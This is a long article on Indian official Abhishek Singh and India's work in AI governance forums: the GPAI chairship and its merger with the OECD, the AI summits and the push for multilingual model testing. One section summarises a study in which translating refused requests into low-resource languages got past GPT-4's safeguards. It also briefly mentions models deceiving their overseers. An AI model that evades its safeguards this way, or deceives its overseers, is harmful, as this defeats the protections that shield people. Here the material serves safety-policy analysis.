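# Abhishek Singh in international AI forums: the Global Partnership on AI, the Global South and AI safety cooperation

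## Singh's offices and the forums where India spoke on AI

Abhishek Singh is an Indian civil servant who ran the IndiaAI Mission, the national government's AI programme, until the spring of 2026. In those years India pressed for a larger say in global AI governance, and Singh was one of the officials below ministerial level who argued for it. He belongs to the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), whose officers run districts, state departments and central ministries regardless of which party holds office. He joined the service in 1995 and was assigned to Nagaland, a small state on the border with Myanmar.

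India presented its position on AI mainly in three forums: the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body it chaired in 2024; a series of summits that began in England in 2023 and came to New Delhi in February 2026; and the United Nations.

### Posts in New Delhi

Singh's second spell at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) began on 2 October 2019 and lasted six and a half years, according to Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle*, which has the fullest list of his posts. At various times he was chief executive of MyGov, the government's platform for consulting citizens; the National e-Governance Division, which manages digital government projects; the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the ministry; and the IndiaAI Mission. A speaker profile from the International Institute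 of Communications, *Abhishek Singh*, adds a post outside MeitY, as head of Karmayogi Bharat, which runs online training for civil servants.

He also held the rank of additional secretary at MeitY, one step below the ministry's top civil servant. The same profile lists his responsibilities there as AI and emerging technologies, human-centred computing, and Bhashini, the government's translation programme for Indian languages. SEMICON India's *Abhishek Singh*, another conference biography, also lists cyber security and digital skilling. Bhashini gave him experience of language technology from the government's side, and he would later argue abroad that AI companies should test their models in more of the world's languages.

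On 21 April 2025 he also became the eighteenth director general of the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the in-house technology agency behind much of the central government's computing, according to the centre's magazine, Informatics. For most of a year he headed the NIC while running the AI programme and holding a senior ministry portfolio, and international talks were a small part of his work.

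The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, so anything Singh said at GPAI meetings in 2023 came before the mission existed. Its budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) pays for compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and for Indian-built models, datasets, finance for start-ups and ethical frameworks. Asianet Newsable (2026), citing ministry figures, reported that by June 2026 the mission had brought in more than 38,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that supply most AI compute, and had picked twelve teams to build models.

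*Time* put Singh on its 2025 TIME100 AI list. Editors choose the list, so a place on it is weak evidence of influence in negotiations. According to Deccan Herald's *Who are persons of Indian origin in Time's 2025 list of 100* (2025), the entry was about his domestic work, mainly voice technology for about 500 million citizens with poor access to online services. Singh gave the example of a farmer who phones a toll-free number to ask what to do about a crop.

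### The transfer of March 2026

In an order dated 31 March 2026, the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which approves senior postings, moved Singh from MeitY to the National Testing Agency (NTA) as director general. The NTA is under the Ministry of Education and runs India's big entrance examinations, including those for medical and engineering colleges. Business Today (2026) noted that the order came about a month after the New Delhi summit, which had drawn complaints about logistics and security. In the summit's best-known embarrassment, a private university had to leave after showing a Chinese-made robot dog as its own invention.

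The only evidence connecting the two is their timing, and Tech Observer found no official document that linked them. The same reshuffle moved several other senior officers, and the civil service generally prefers to rotate people out of a ministry long before six years. The government also temporarily upgraded the NTA post so that Singh could hold it at the rank and pay of a full secretary, which would be unusual if the move were meant to show displeasure. The agency also needed someone after allegations of a leaked paper in the 2024 medical entrance examination led to street protests, Supreme Court petitions and a federal criminal investigation.

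IndiaAI took more than nine weeks to announce a successor. On 5 June 2026 it named Saurabh Vijay, a 1998-batch officer of the Maharashtra cadre, as chief executive and Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, as chief operating officer. Vijay already headed the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues the country's biometric identity numbers, and Elets eGov described IndiaAI as an additional charge. Singh's other two posts went to Priyank Bharti, an officer from Punjab, according to the trade notice *Priyank Bharti appointed MeitY Additional Secretary, NIC DG*. Vijay had come to the identity authority from the Maharashtra finance department, so he had no evident part in preparing the February summit, whose follow-up he inherited.

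Singh was still at the NTA in September 2026. In Hindustan Times' *NTA aims to export Indian exam system as global 'digital public good'* (2026), he described plans to offer India's examination system to other countries.

### Who speaks for India

Ministers commit India to international texts on AI, and three from MeitY are relevant here. Ashwini Vaishnaw has been the cabinet minister in charge since 2021. Rajeev Chandrasekhar was the junior minister until June 2024 and represented India at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. Jitin Prasada succeeded him. Prime Minister Narendra Modi speaks at the largest events and co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit with President Emmanuel Macron of France.

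Before ministers meet, officials such as Singh prepare drafts, settle wording with their counterparts and sit on the committees that meet between ministerial sessions. Afterwards they explain the result to journalists, companies and conference audiences. For example, ENS-PSL's *Abhishek Singh*, a page from a university conference in Paris, lists him as a speaker in a session on building AI in the Global South. The page is dated 02/11/2025, which most likely means 11 February, the second day of the summit.

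This limits what anyone can infer about Singh's own opinions. Except in the course of official duties, the IAS conduct rules of 1968 bar officers from publicly criticising central government policy or making statements that could embarrass India's relations with a foreign state. When Singh told an audience that India wanted something, it is safest to take that as the government's position. His silence on a point is even weaker evidence of his views, since a serving officer who disagreed would have had to keep quiet.

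Singh's own views may show in the examples he chose and the themes he returned to, such as the farmer on the telephone and the NTA plan. Six months into a job that had nothing to do with AI diplomacy, he was again presenting an Indian public system as something other countries could adopt. It is hard to tell from public statements alone whether he was expressing a conviction or repeating a government theme, because the Indian government has promoted its digital identity and payment systems abroad for years.

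Abhishek Singh shares a surname with Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs. A quotation from "Singh" at an international meeting may therefore come from the minister, a politician with authority to speak for the government.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed GPAI within the G7, the group of large advanced economies, and it started work in June 2020 with India among its founding members. GPAI was meant to turn broad principles for trustworthy AI into practical projects. Governments had already agreed on such principles at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries to which India does not belong.

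The Global Partnership on AI had three layers. A council of ministers set the direction and decided on new members. Below it, a steering committee of government and non-government members oversaw the programme of work. A large group of experts from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society carried out projects on subjects such as responsible AI, data governance and the future of work. The chair rotated among countries, each serving first as incoming chair and then as lead chair. An official of Singh's rank could do the most on the steering committee, where governments and experts dealt with budgets, work plans and the organisation's structure.

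*India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a New Delhi defence and security think tank, identifies two weaknesses in GPAI. China was never a member, which narrowed the reach of any norm GPAI developed, and no mechanism held anyone to account for carrying out a project. The lack of accountability was common to nearly every forum in which India discussed AI in these years. China's absence was part of GPAI's appeal to some members, as it let democracies work on AI among themselves. It also made GPAI an awkward place from which to speak for developing countries, most of which were not members either. In July 2024, during India's year as lead chair, GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI work.

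### The summits

The first summit in the series had a narrower focus. The British government called it, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, to discuss the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2023 was ordinary two years later, so a promise about "frontier models" covers different systems each year. The agenda was mainly about misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon, and loss of human control over AI systems. Companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and several countries then set up AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test models and study the risks.

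South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments there, and ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. India was not in that group, but it joined a wider ministerial statement. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave more time to economic opportunity and public-interest uses of AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused on putting AI to use in farming, health care, schools and public services.

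Researchers at the think tank Carnegie India traced this drift by counting how often each summit's main text refers to AI safety. The figures below come from their collection, *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Nidhi Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Nidhi Singh, like the minister, is a different person from Abhishek Singh.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | References to AI safety | India's part |
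|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Did not endorse the leaders' text |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Co-chaired and endorsed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | Hosted and endorsed |

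A word count is only a rough measure of a summit's work on safety. At New Delhi, one of the seven working groups was titled "Safe and Trusted AI", and AI companies signed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, voluntary promises that include more testing across languages and cultures. Most of the decline had also happened by Paris, before India's summit. Still, the table shows that as the texts contained less about safety, more governments endorsed them, and the United States and Britain came back. Much of the dispute over the 2026 summit declaration is about whether the wider agreement was worth having less in it about safety. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

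Of the four hosts, New Delhi was the first from the Global South, a loose name for lower- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The label is more political than geographical, since India lies entirely north of the equator and Australia is not included. No treaty defines the group, and nobody keeps a list of members. China often counts itself as a member, but other governments and analysts disagree. India has presented itself as a voice for these countries since at least January 2023, when Modi held the first of several online summits under that name, but no body of Global South states appointed it. Singh's statements about what the Global South needs are therefore India's account, and Kenya or Brazil might give a different one.

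### The United Nations

The UN is the only one of the three settings where every country has a seat. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI only in March 2024, calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. MP-IDSA counts 125 co-sponsors for it and more than 140 for a companion resolution later that year on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Neither is binding. In September 2024, governments also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy with a chapter on AI.

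The General Assembly set up two new bodies in August 2025 as a result of the compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and report on research into the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested groups, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The older Internet Governance Forum has met every year since 2006. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners attend it on an equal footing. Because it makes no decisions, it is a convenient place for officials to test arguments before negotiations.

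### Three New Delhi declarations

GPAI ministers adopted a text in New Delhi in December 2023 and another in July 2024, and the AI summit of February 2026 produced a third. Publications may call any of them the "New Delhi Declaration", sometimes without a date. The G20 leaders' declaration of September 2023, which has only a short passage on AI, is also named after the city. Readers can distinguish the three AI texts by year and body, as the 2023 GPAI declaration, the 2024 GPAI declaration and the 2026 summit declaration.

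## India's chairing of the Global Partnership on AI, 2023 to 2024

GPAI's members elected India as their next chair in November 2022, with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes, according to Digital India's government page *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. India served as incoming chair in 2023, while Japan led, and as lead chair in 2024. In Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, an interview from about March 2026, Singh said that India had chaired GPAI in 2023. This was slightly wrong but understandable. A new lead chair takes over at the annual summit, which India hosted from 12 to 14 December 2023, so nearly all of India's time in the lead fell in 2024.

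### What India asked for in October 2023

Two months before taking over as chair, India presented its plans at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. In his application for the session, *India-GPAI Session Proposal for IGF 2023*, Singh (2023) described GPAI as "built around" the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles that OECD governments adopted in 2019. He also promised a talk on making GPAI more inclusive and its work more relevant to the Global South.

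Kavita Bhatia, who coordinated emerging technologies at MeitY, gave that talk after Singh introduced her. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), she says India's most important aim was to give GPAI an independent identity as the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, as the World Health Organization (WHO) is for health. The raw captions from IGF (2023) are badly garbled, but they also attribute the WHO comparison to Bhatia rather than Singh.

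Singh instead compared GPAI to the Internet Governance Forum. People treated the forum as the "go-to place" for internet questions, he said, and GPAI should likewise become "the prime body" on AI, bringing together all nations along with industry, universities and civil society. The WHO is a treaty-based organisation that can adopt binding health regulations, while the forum takes no decisions. Neither official said which of these GPAI should resemble, and the difference matters a good deal if GPAI is meant to lead the world on AI.

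Both wanted more members and wanted countries to share the means of building AI. Singh asked whether governments could set up shared compute and datasets for research. He credited the idea to Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, who he said "very often talks about building a CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund jointly. Paic replied that a few large companies did much of the research, while public laboratories lagged behind and governments scattered their money. He suggested that GPAI might link up with the computing grid that serves CERN's main accelerator.

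A government representative from Slovakia, which was not a GPAI member, then asked how open the New Delhi summit would be to non-members. Singh answered that only members could attend the ministerial and other official meetings on 13 and 14 December. Non-members could attend the side events, the keynote talks and the exhibition, where India would show its digital public systems. They could not join GPAI before the summit, since Paic had just explained that applications for 2023 had closed.

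Membership bodies usually meet in private, so there was nothing improper in this. But governments outside GPAI could see Indian start-ups at the expo while having no say in what ministers wrote about developing countries. Singh pointed to a more open precedent, a meeting on digital public infrastructure in Pune that June. India had received almost 50 countries from outside the G20 there, and eight of them signed agreements to adopt Indian systems. The agreements were useful to those eight countries but gave them no part in setting rules.

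### The argument for one global framework

Singh gave his fullest case for common rules on 4 December 2023, at the Global Technology Summit, a Delhi conference run by the foreign ministry and Carnegie India. He added to it in conversation with a reporter. As recounted in ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI, says MeitY official* (2023), the argument has roughly four steps:

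1. Without a global framework, AI may stay in the hands of a few companies and countries, and everyone else will miss its benefits.
2. The G7's Hiroshima process, the G20 declaration, the Bletchley declaration and the American rules already have elements in common.
3. Governments should bring these together under "one umbrella", a single policy with light-touch regulation that leaves room for innovation and prevents harm to users.
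4. Governments have to act together if they want large technology companies to comply.

Singh hoped the GPAI summit would produce a declaration reaffirming the shared principles. The principles he named were access to compute, secure and accessible datasets, unbiased algorithms, and ways of assessing AI products.

Few people would dispute that a handful of firms and countries dominate AI, but it is doubtful that a global policy would change this. Leading companies are ahead because they have chips, data, engineers and capital, and a common rulebook would give none of these to Senegal. Singh seems to have recognized this, since he put compute and datasets on his list. But sharing them takes money, which light-touch regulation does not raise. Even if everything he said about concentration is right, poorer countries may need a computing fund more than they need a global policy.

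The claim about common elements is true of the vocabulary, since almost all the texts use "safe" and "trustworthy", but the governments behind them had different aims. The G7 was drafting voluntary conduct rules for developers of advanced AI. Bletchley was about the dangers of frontier models, and the G20 passage leaned towards using AI for development. Singh presumably used "American rules" to mean President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so an umbrella framework built in December 2023 would have lost one of its components within fourteen months.

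GPAI's later meetings show that shared wording guarantees little. In the declaration from GPAI (2024), ministers meeting in July 2024 reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD Recommendation and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. When someone at the Belgrade meeting that December proposed citing the UNESCO text again, the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned" on it, according to the meeting record from GPAI (2024). GPAI had taken in many new members by then, so the objection may have come from a government that never agreed to the July text. According to the same record, all the delegations accepted a passage on gender gaps, but one stated in writing that it understood "gender" only as the treaty of the International Criminal Court defines it.

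Agreeing on "light-touch" rules was even harder. On 9 December, between Singh's panel and the GPAI summit, EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, which imposes binding duties on companies, with large fines for violations. The EU was a founding member of GPAI. A framework that suited both the EU and India would have had to be loose enough to let each keep the rules it already wanted.

"User harm" is also a narrower idea than it sounds. It covers a farmer who gets bad advice from a chatbot, but it fits poorly with the main worries at Bletchley. If someone used a model to design a pathogen, for example, the victims would mostly be people who had never used the model.

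GPAI's reliance on OECD principles raises the question of whether it could speak for the Global South. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the principles, and G20 leaders, including India's, endorsed a version in 2019. The larger obstacle is that OECD governments wrote the Recommendation that contains them and revised it in 2024, so countries that adhere later accept a finished text.

GPAI also lacked the mandate India had in mind. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), the United States and some large European governments insisted from the outset that GPAI should supply practical tools and leave norm-setting to policymakers in places such as the OECD and the European Commission. If that account is right, India was campaigning for a role that its most powerful partners had already ruled out. The strongest argument for Singh's plan is that Brazil, Argentina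 and Senegal belonged to GPAI but not to the G7, so building on GPAI would at least have included more countries.

### The two declarations

Ministers adopted the 2023 GPAI declaration on 13 December after about five hours of talks, according to The Assam Tribune's *GPAI member countries adopt New Delhi declaration on AI, its responsible use* (2023). Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister, told reporters that all the countries had decided AI "should not be left to one or two countries alone", according to ThePrint (2023). GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) is worded more cautiously. The table compares it with the 2024 declaration on the points that mattered most to India's plan.

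| Subject | December 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Ministers reaffirm their dedication to an "independent and unique identity" | Ministers recall that pledge, then announce the integrated partnership with the OECD |
| Low- and middle-income countries | A commitment to diverse membership, with "particular focus" on them | The same commitment, almost word for word |
| Risks of advanced AI | Disinformation, unemployment, unfairness, intellectual property and privacy, threats to rights and democracy | Most of these, plus safety and security, malicious use, children's wellbeing, the environment and digital divides |
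| Equal footing | No clause | Members take part "without distinction or disparities", whether or not they belong to the OECD |
| Shared compute and data | Support for India's "intention" to promote projects | No clause |

Singh's "prime body" became "a nodal initiative that plays a key role". In Indian official English, a nodal agency is the one in charge of coordinating the others, so Indian readers could take this as a success. Elsewhere a node is one point in a network, and the same sentence places GPAI's role within wider "global cooperation", so the wording could satisfy both sides.

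The single framework made even less progress. Ministers promised to work on AI rules "within our respective jurisdictions", nearly the opposite of what Singh had asked for nine days earlier. They acknowledged the Hiroshima, Bletchley and G20 texts as "steps towards working together" but made no plan to combine them.

Ministers supported India's intention to promote access to compute, datasets, algorithms and software "among GPAI Members". Bhatia had spoken in Kyoto of countries without such access, most of which were outside GPAI. In a separate paragraph, the ministers supported building skills and infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries generally, but committed no money and set no deadline.

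By July 2024 the ministerial text no longer included the resource plan. India held a session on "collaborative AI" at the summit, and GPAI's report on the event (2024) lists the session itself as an outcome, but no pledge of machines or data. One panellist, Mathieu Marcotte of GPAI's Montreal centre, complained of a gap between agreed solutions and their implementation, which he blamed on political unwillingness and too little support for developing countries. India returned to shared computing at the 2026 summit.

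The passage on advanced AI, by contrast, became stronger on safety during India's year. In 2023 ministers listed mostly social and economic harms, with nothing like the concern about dangerous misuse raised at Bletchley. In 2024 they added "safety and security and potential malicious uses", but they created no testing scheme and imposed no duties on developers.

In the 2024 GPAI declaration, ministers "reaffirm" their commitment to a diverse membership, but on independence they only recognise the earlier declaration, "where we stated our dedication" to it. They announce the merger three paragraphs later.

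### How the merger came about

GPAI had never been very independent. The OECD had hosted its secretariat since 2020 under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to expire in December 2023. Members spent part of 2023 negotiating a replacement but failed to agree on one. According to a concept note that ministers annexed to the 2024 declaration (GPAI, 2024), members then extended the hosting arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and at the New Delhi summit also welcomed a proposal from "the Chair" for a small working group on GPAI's future. The Chair was presumably India, though Japan was handing over that week.

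Eighteen members joined the group at first, and it met five times between January and May. On 7 March it put two options to the executive council, where officials from all member countries sat:

- GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat outside the OECD.
- GPAI could form a new joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name.

The council chose the joint body the same day. It approved the final details on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to object in writing, with silence counting as consent. The substance was therefore settled before the New Delhi meeting began on 3 July, and two days before the secretariat would have lost its host.

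Singh's part in this is mostly undocumented. He sat on GPAI's steering committee in 2023, and he told the Kyoto audience that India was working with the secretariat and members on expansion. According to GPAI's summit report, he said at the opening of the July 2024 summit that India was "working closely" with members, the OECD and the Global South on a future vision. The concept note names no individuals. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid to make* (2024) cites unnamed government insiders and credits MeitY with six months of intense negotiation, but does not mention Singh. Jitin Prasada, by then the junior minister, chaired the ministerial meeting (Press Information Bureau, 2024).

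An additional secretary with this portfolio probably took part in the talks, but no published source shows which option he preferred in March or how he argued for it. Bhatia's call for an independent identity sounds closer to the option India did not get, though India may have changed its mind once it saw the cost.

### Lost independence or wider reach

GPAI arguably lost some independence when it integrated with the OECD. The integrated partnership works under OECD rules of procedure, and an OECD secretariat serves it. Members approve the partnership's budget, but only as part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD countries adopt, and India is not one of them. Paic had told the Kyoto audience that the old steering committee reserved one government seat for an emerging or developing country, but the concept note has no such seat in the new steering group. This is a small loss, because that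 group takes no decisions and every member sits in the plenary, which does.

However, GPAI had little independence to lose. According to Brookings, Canada and France controlled its substantive work, its funding was unstable and staff kept leaving. Brookings estimates that any new international body would need five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI members were each paying 54,000 euros towards the secretariat, which would have come to less than 1.6 million euros even if all 29 had paid. A secretariat outside the OECD would have needed either much higher fees or a rich patron, and relying on a patron would again have raised the problem of independence. After the merger, the fee for members outside the OECD fell to 20,000 euros.

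Members' equal footing has also held up reasonably well in practice. India co-chaired the plenary for the rest of 2024, Serbia was a co-chair in 2025, and Singapore co-chaired the council meeting of February 2026, though none of the three belongs to the OECD. Decisions require consensus, which strongly protects a country like India because any member can block a decision, but it also lets a single member keep an applicant out.

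The merger probably took away GPAI's chance of becoming independent more than any independence it already had, and it made the organisation more stable. That trade-off is fair for a forum on trustworthy AI, but less favourable for India, which had promised to bring in the Global South, because of which countries became members.

### Members from the Global South

GPAI grew from 28 countries to 44, with the EU as an additional member throughout. Reports usually give the growth as 29 to 44 members, which counts the EU in the first figure but not the second. The OECD names Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore as the six countries outside its own membership. All six were already in GPAI, so the sixteen additions were all OECD members. One of them was Slovakia, which had asked in Kyoto how an outsider might attend and co-chaired the plenary with India about a year later.

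The number of members from the Global South depends on how the term is defined. The count below covers developing and emerging economies in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It includes Chile, a high-income country, and leaves out Singapore, Serbia and Türkiye.

| Date | Countries in GPAI | From the Global South | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 28 | 5 (Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico, Senegal) | 18% |
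| July 2024 | 44 | 8 (adding Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica) | 18% |
| February 2026 | 46 | 8, or 9 with Saudi Arabia | 17% or 20% |

If Serbia and Türkiye are also counted, the share falls slightly, from 25% in December 2023 to 22% or 24% in February 2026. Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica became members because they already belonged to the OECD. Senegal is still the only African member.

Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger. The council welcomed both in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and presented them in its summary as a sign of momentum (GPAI, 2026). Malta is a high-income EU state. Saudi Arabia is the first Arab member (Zawya, *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership*, 2026), and some definitions of the Global South include it, but it is a rich G20 economy and hardly the kind of country ministers had in mind when they promised a focus on low- and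 middle-income countries in December 2023. No such country has entered by application since then. Insiders cited by Firstpost had spoken of 65 members by February, apparently meaning February 2025.

At a round table during the July 2024 summit, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, called for more Global South countries to join GPAI. Delegates attended from Cuba, Malaysia, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Sri Lanka, none of which were members. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* currently lists none of the seven as members. It does not list Peru either, although a former Peruvian government adviser had asked Singh's panel in Kyoto how her country could join.

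The conditions for joining may explain part of this. An applicant must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it is already promoting responsible AI, have experts to nominate, pay an annual fee of 20,000 euros and get the consent of every member. For a government with a small digital ministry, finding the experts is probably harder than paying the fee. Some governments may also see little point in joining when they have a seat at the UN for free. At the February 2026 meeting, council members backed a policy toolkit that GPAI would develop with non-member countries. The toolkit may reach more of the Global South than enlargement has.

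## The case for testing frontier models in Global South languages and settings

On 20 February 2026, the day GPAI's council met in New Delhi, Singh spoke for about five minutes at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The network is a much looser body than GPAI. It brings together research institutes and civil society groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and researchers can take part regardless of which organisations their governments belong to. Singh's argument is clear enough in Digital Watch's transcript, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), although the speech-recognition software that produced it garbled many names.

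### Singh's argument

Singh started from the premise that nobody objects to safe and trusted AI. A panel of scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had already described the risks of frontier models in a report written for the summits, but Singh said that "just identifying the risk is not sufficient". Before a country can deal with a risk, it has to be able to detect it in a particular model, which requires technical tools and benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions).

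Most benchmarks are mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages and many dialects. Singh said India had no benchmarks for how well models answer prompts in those languages on different subjects, and that many other countries had the same problem. Few organisations have the expertise to build them. He named a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, Microsoft Research, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD. The network was meant to get their tools and studies to what he called the "global majority", a term some people prefer to Global South.

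He also responded to the objection that safety work stifles innovation, saying that India's main aim was to spread AI to more users and that limiting harm was part of doing so responsibly. This fits his case for benchmarks, since a health ministry that knows a model works in Odia has a better reason to use it.

The weak point in this argument is that it uses "risk" in two senses. Bengio's panel is best known for its work on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control, whereas a benchmark in Odia would mostly measure whether the model gives good answers. The two subjects do overlap. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel's report also calls AI progress "jagged" and notes how poorly systems perform outside English. Still, someone could accept everything Singh said about language and think that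 he had done nothing to reduce the most serious risks.

### How a model can pass in English and miss an emergency

Rachel Sibande, who works on AI in Africa for the Gates Foundation, gave the best example at the launch. She described an advice service for pregnant women in Malawi, her home country. When a woman tells the service that her waters have broken, it should send her to a health facility. But the phrase she uses in the local language translates literally into English as "I have thrown away water".

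Suppose the service translates each message into English, gives it to a model and translates the reply back. The model may have a perfect score on an English test of pregnancy emergencies because the questions use the phrases English-speaking patients use. But when it receives a sentence about discarded water, it has no obvious reason to raise an alarm. The translation software also meets the usual standard, since it got the words right. Engineers who tested the model and the translation software separately could pass both.

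Translating the English test into Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, might not expose the problem, because a professional translator could render "my waters have broken" with a textbook term that few patients use. To catch the failure, a test writer would have to start from the phrases women in Malawi use, and a nurse or midwife would have to specify the correct response. The developers would also need to count separately how many emergencies the service failed to refer, because one missed phrase among a thousand questions barely changes average accuracy.

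Sibande's case was hypothetical, and she did not name a model that had failed in this way. A strong model that knew it was talking to a pregnant woman might well work out what she meant, but the only way to find out is to test it.

Bhatia and colleagues give a similar example from India, where tuberculosis is common. If developers translate a health test written for a Western country, it may contain few of the questions that Indian patients would ask about the disease. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, instead developed a set of tests called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who knew which words people use and how long an answer they want.

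Language benchmarks would miss some failures because they have little to do with words. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, described a farming service that speaks to women in a male-sounding voice. She said the voice itself can make matters worse where violence against women is common and nobody has consulted the community. She added that something similar had happened in an earlier internet project.

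### Evidence from multilingual tests

The most relevant evidence comes from a 2025 joint exercise by government testing bodies, published as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, with participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They tested two openly downloadable models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Kiswahili, Malay and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model graded the answers.

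The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Human and automated graders also disagreed to varying degrees, so developers cannot rely on automated grading alone. Telugu is one of India's 22 official languages and has more than 80 million speakers, but India did not take part.

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan et al., 2025) tested the accuracy of 36 models on the same 11,829 exam questions in each of 29 languages. Scores were markedly lower in languages with little training data, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Because the questions were identical, language is the most likely explanation for the differences. But a translated exam would miss the kind of failure Sibande described.

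In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life. Experts in India wrote the questions in twelve languages, counting English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 34.9%. The score was low partly because OpenAI had kept questions that its own models found hard. The questions differ between languages, so the results can't be used to rank the languages. IndQA shows that Singh overstated the gap when he said there were no specific linguistic benchmarks, although there were too few.

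All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much stronger, and the gap for large languages such as Hindi has probably narrowed. That assumption is less safe for languages with few speakers online, because hardly anyone measures how well models handle them. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Many of the tests are also too general to show how a model would perform in a clinic or a school.

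The survey counted languages, which understates how much testing is needed. Chair said Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and Masakhane is building datasets for 50 of them. Kiswahili has a relatively large amount of data, but people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak it very differently. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, spoke of thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings. She also said companies have to repeat the tests after release because a model's behaviour can shift. A modest programme of 500 prompts in each of India's 22 languages, for five fields such as health and farming, would come to 55,000 prompts. Someone would have to write them, and fluent speakers would have to check at least a sample of the answers for every new model.

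### Misuse and loss of control

Better language coverage helps against some misuse. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) took harmful requests that the model almost always refused in English and translated them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one of several such languages got past the model's safeguards. GPT-4 is long out of date, but anyone with translation software can still use the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest, so a gap in Zulu endangers people who don't speak it. This is a stronger argument for multilingual testing than the one Singh made, because it gives rich countries a selfish reason to fund it.

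Multilingual testing does much less about loss of control. If a model learned to deceive its overseers, testing it in 22 languages might turn up an odd answer or two, but nobody would design a test for deception that way. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" were constantly discussed in the summit's corridors but missing from the official outcome. Multilingual testing does not have to solve every problem to be worth doing, but the objection is fair to the extent that governments treat such testing as their safety policy for frontier AI. Singh's opening reference to Bengio's report made it easy to see the testing that way.

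### The Frontier AI Impact Commitments

The day before the launch, the cabinet minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had announced the Frontier AI Impact Commitments with Modi and company leaders on stage. Singh called them a "huge achievement" and said that a colleague, named in the transcript as Kalika, had led the work on them. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), an "Abhishek" is among those called to the stage. This was probably Abhishek Upperwal, founder of the Indian start-up Soket, and not Singh, because the minister was inviting heads of companies.

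Nidhi Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy briefing, names eleven:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from North America
- BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket from India

None of the eleven is Chinese. Singh overstated participation when he told the launch audience that "all models" had committed, since people in developing countries widely use free models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

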